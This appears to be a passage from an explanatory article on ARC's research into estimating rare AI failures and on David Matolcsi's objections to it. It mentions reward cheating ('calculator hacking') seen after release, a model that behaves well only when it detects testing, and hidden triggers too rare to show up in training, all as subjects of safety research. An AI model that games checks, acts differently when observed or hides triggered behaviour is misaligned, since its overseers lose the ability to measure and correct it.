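(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If 1 in 100,000 queries triggers a failure, there is a 99% chance that it will not appear in 1,000 test queries but will appear at least once in a million queries in use. In that case, fitting a curve to the test queries would not help, because none of them contains any trace of the failure.

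The test queries also have to resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations from a previous model's users and had the new model write the next reply. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating that was 21 times as common as predicted (35 instead of 1.7 per 100,000). Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 and recommend traditional stress tests for rarer dangers.

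*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, severely waste computing resources, using as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, so the estimates don't measure how often ordinary users would see this behaviour.

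### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to use its estimates to change models as well as to measure them. *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme that searches for input distributions on which the detector would flag the model's outputs most often, while training adjusts the weights to lower that frequency. Developers already do something similar in adversarial training, where they look for inputs that make the model fail and train on them, but they have nothing to train on if they find no such input. A mechanistic estimate could in principle show that a failure is too likely before anyone has seen it, and gradient descent could then lower the estimate.

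For the same reason, Wu and Hilton consider importance sampling less promising for training. It has to find inputs on which the model fails, so training against its estimate is essentially adversarial training. QLD doesn't need to find such inputs, and it would give a new kind of training signal even where its estimates are less accurate than those of importance sampling.

They worry most about a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. Its developers could define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might receive in use, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs from that distribution. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

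Nobody has done this with a trained language model. ARC's closest result is the very small student network that learned from calculated estimates instead of samples. The scheme also needs a detector that the model can't fool, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

### Inputs that have no formula

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that any of this will work. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, starts with the inputs. Suppose we discover that a model misbehaves whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is

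(2/10,000)³ = 8 · 10⁻¹²

But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. If the three properties always came together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher than if they were independent. This correlation is a fact about people, and analysing the model's weights may not reveal it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes learning about the inputs from samples and using mechanistic reasoning only for the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a simple example in which the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean. One estimates the mean from the samples, then calculates the model's average output over the fitted distribution. The squared error is still inversely proportional to the number of samples, but it is smaller than the error from running the model on each sample and averaging the outputs.

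That is a modest gain, and it requires knowing the shape of the distribution. The shape matters far more for rare failures, because almost all of the probability of failure may come from a region with no samples. ARC's researcher describes the problem as a series of well-defined technical questions that ARC has spent very little time on.

### Facts that have no short explanation

Matolcsi also worries more generally about facts that a model picks up from its training data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of the weights will explain those events. Anyone explaining the model has to take such facts as given. But if they may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts may be taken as given.

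Explaining too much would also be a problem. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity connects the two. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

In 2026 ARC gave a bolder answer than the one Matolcsi had heard there. It now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as two chess programs playing each other. It accepts facts as given only if they concern data from an unknown source, and it prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a good explanation should derive it from something simpler. This draws a clearer line between what to explain and what to accept, but makes the goal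 much more demanding. *Returning to ARC*, by Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, lists separating facts about the environment from the workings of the model as something ARC still has to achieve.

### What the estimate should estimate

When Matolcsi worked at ARC, the usual reply to such problems was that an estimate needs to be only as good as what the model "knows". Matolcsi finds this ambiguous. It could mean the probability that a scheming model uses in its planning, such as its estimate of how likely a good opportunity is. But that number appears in the model's reasoning on a single occasion, and Matolcsi doesn't see how following distributions through the layers would find it. Extracting it amounts to the old problem of making a model reveal its beliefs. "Knows" could also refer to expectations that training has built into the weights. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand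 this reading and still could not explain it.

The matching sampling principle removes the ambiguity when the inputs are exactly defined. The target is then the true average, and accuracy is measured against that of sampling. With real data the ambiguity partly returns, because ARC wants its description of the world to include roughly the facts that the model has learned.

Even a well-defined probability can be infeasible to calculate. Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is to respond to ten random dictionary words with at least 100 words that end in a particular threat. There are so many unlikely ways this could happen that adding up their probabilities seems impossible. Methods like that of Yang and colleagues might now give a rough answer for a small model, but they would do so by producing examples rather than reasoning from the weights.

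### Triggers too rare to register

A model could also make its bad behaviour depend on a trigger that nobody can produce in advance. Any distribution that developers write down would assign this trigger an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimator would return an astronomically small risk. The training signal from that estimate would be, as Matolcsi puts it, "lost in the noise". If ordinary mistakes contribute 10⁻⁹ to the estimate and the trigger contributes 10⁻³⁰⁰, training will reduce the ordinary mistakes and leave the triggered behaviour in place.

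ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated versions of the method. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests instead using the estimator during a particular incident to estimate the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. This probability should rise sharply once the model starts to act on its plan, and nobody would have to guess the signal beforehand. This would detect the behaviour at the last moment instead of training it away. Christiano notes that it also fails if the model acts in a way that an investigation would not uncover.

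Matolcsi raises two further difficulties for training. The search for bad distributions has to describe realistic inputs on which the model might fail, even though it can't identify a specific input that causes a failure. This seems harder than finding a failure. A model trained to lower an imperfect risk estimate may also learn to exploit the estimate's errors, lowering the estimate without reducing the risk.

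### Scrambled weights and explanations made during training

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that finished weights alone are enough for any estimator. Cryptographers call the program scrambling described earlier indistinguishability obfuscation. Strictly, it guarantees that if two equally long programs behave identically, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. ARC expects that mechanistic analysis would be hopeless if someone scrambled a network's weights this way.

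This doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles anything, and the circuits researchers have found in small networks suggest that it often leaves readable structure behind. But ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, including for a model whose structure is very hard to recover, so it plans to update the explanation at each step of training.

The program that writes the explanation would have access to the same random choices and examples as the training program. Whenever training adds something to the weights, the explaining program would add corresponding advice for the estimator. In ARC's example, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. The advice would also contain this fact, so the estimated risk of a plan to sell those refrigerators would go up even if no human knew about the danger. Writing the explanation could double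 the cost of training, which ARC considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

The plan also has practical problems. Language models first learn to predict text and only later learn to act as assistants, so work on the explanation has to begin before anyone knows which behaviour it will need to cover. Matolcsi notes that a company might build its new model on top of one it trained years earlier, and ARC might then have to ask the company to start from scratch.

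### The odds

Matolcsi puts the probability that the full programme succeeds at about 0%, and left ARC for that reason. ARC's researchers usually said 10–20% at the time, and Christiano said 10% in 2026. He still estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and thinks this is enough to justify the work.

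Matolcsi and Christiano disagree more about ARC's research as a whole than about its parts. Matolcsi thinks that lowering an estimated failure rate could be useful even if nobody takes the number literally, though far simpler tools than ARC has in mind could do this, and that the research may produce some practical technique along the way. They also agree on what would count as progress. Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different tasks, and Christiano says that explaining the networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.
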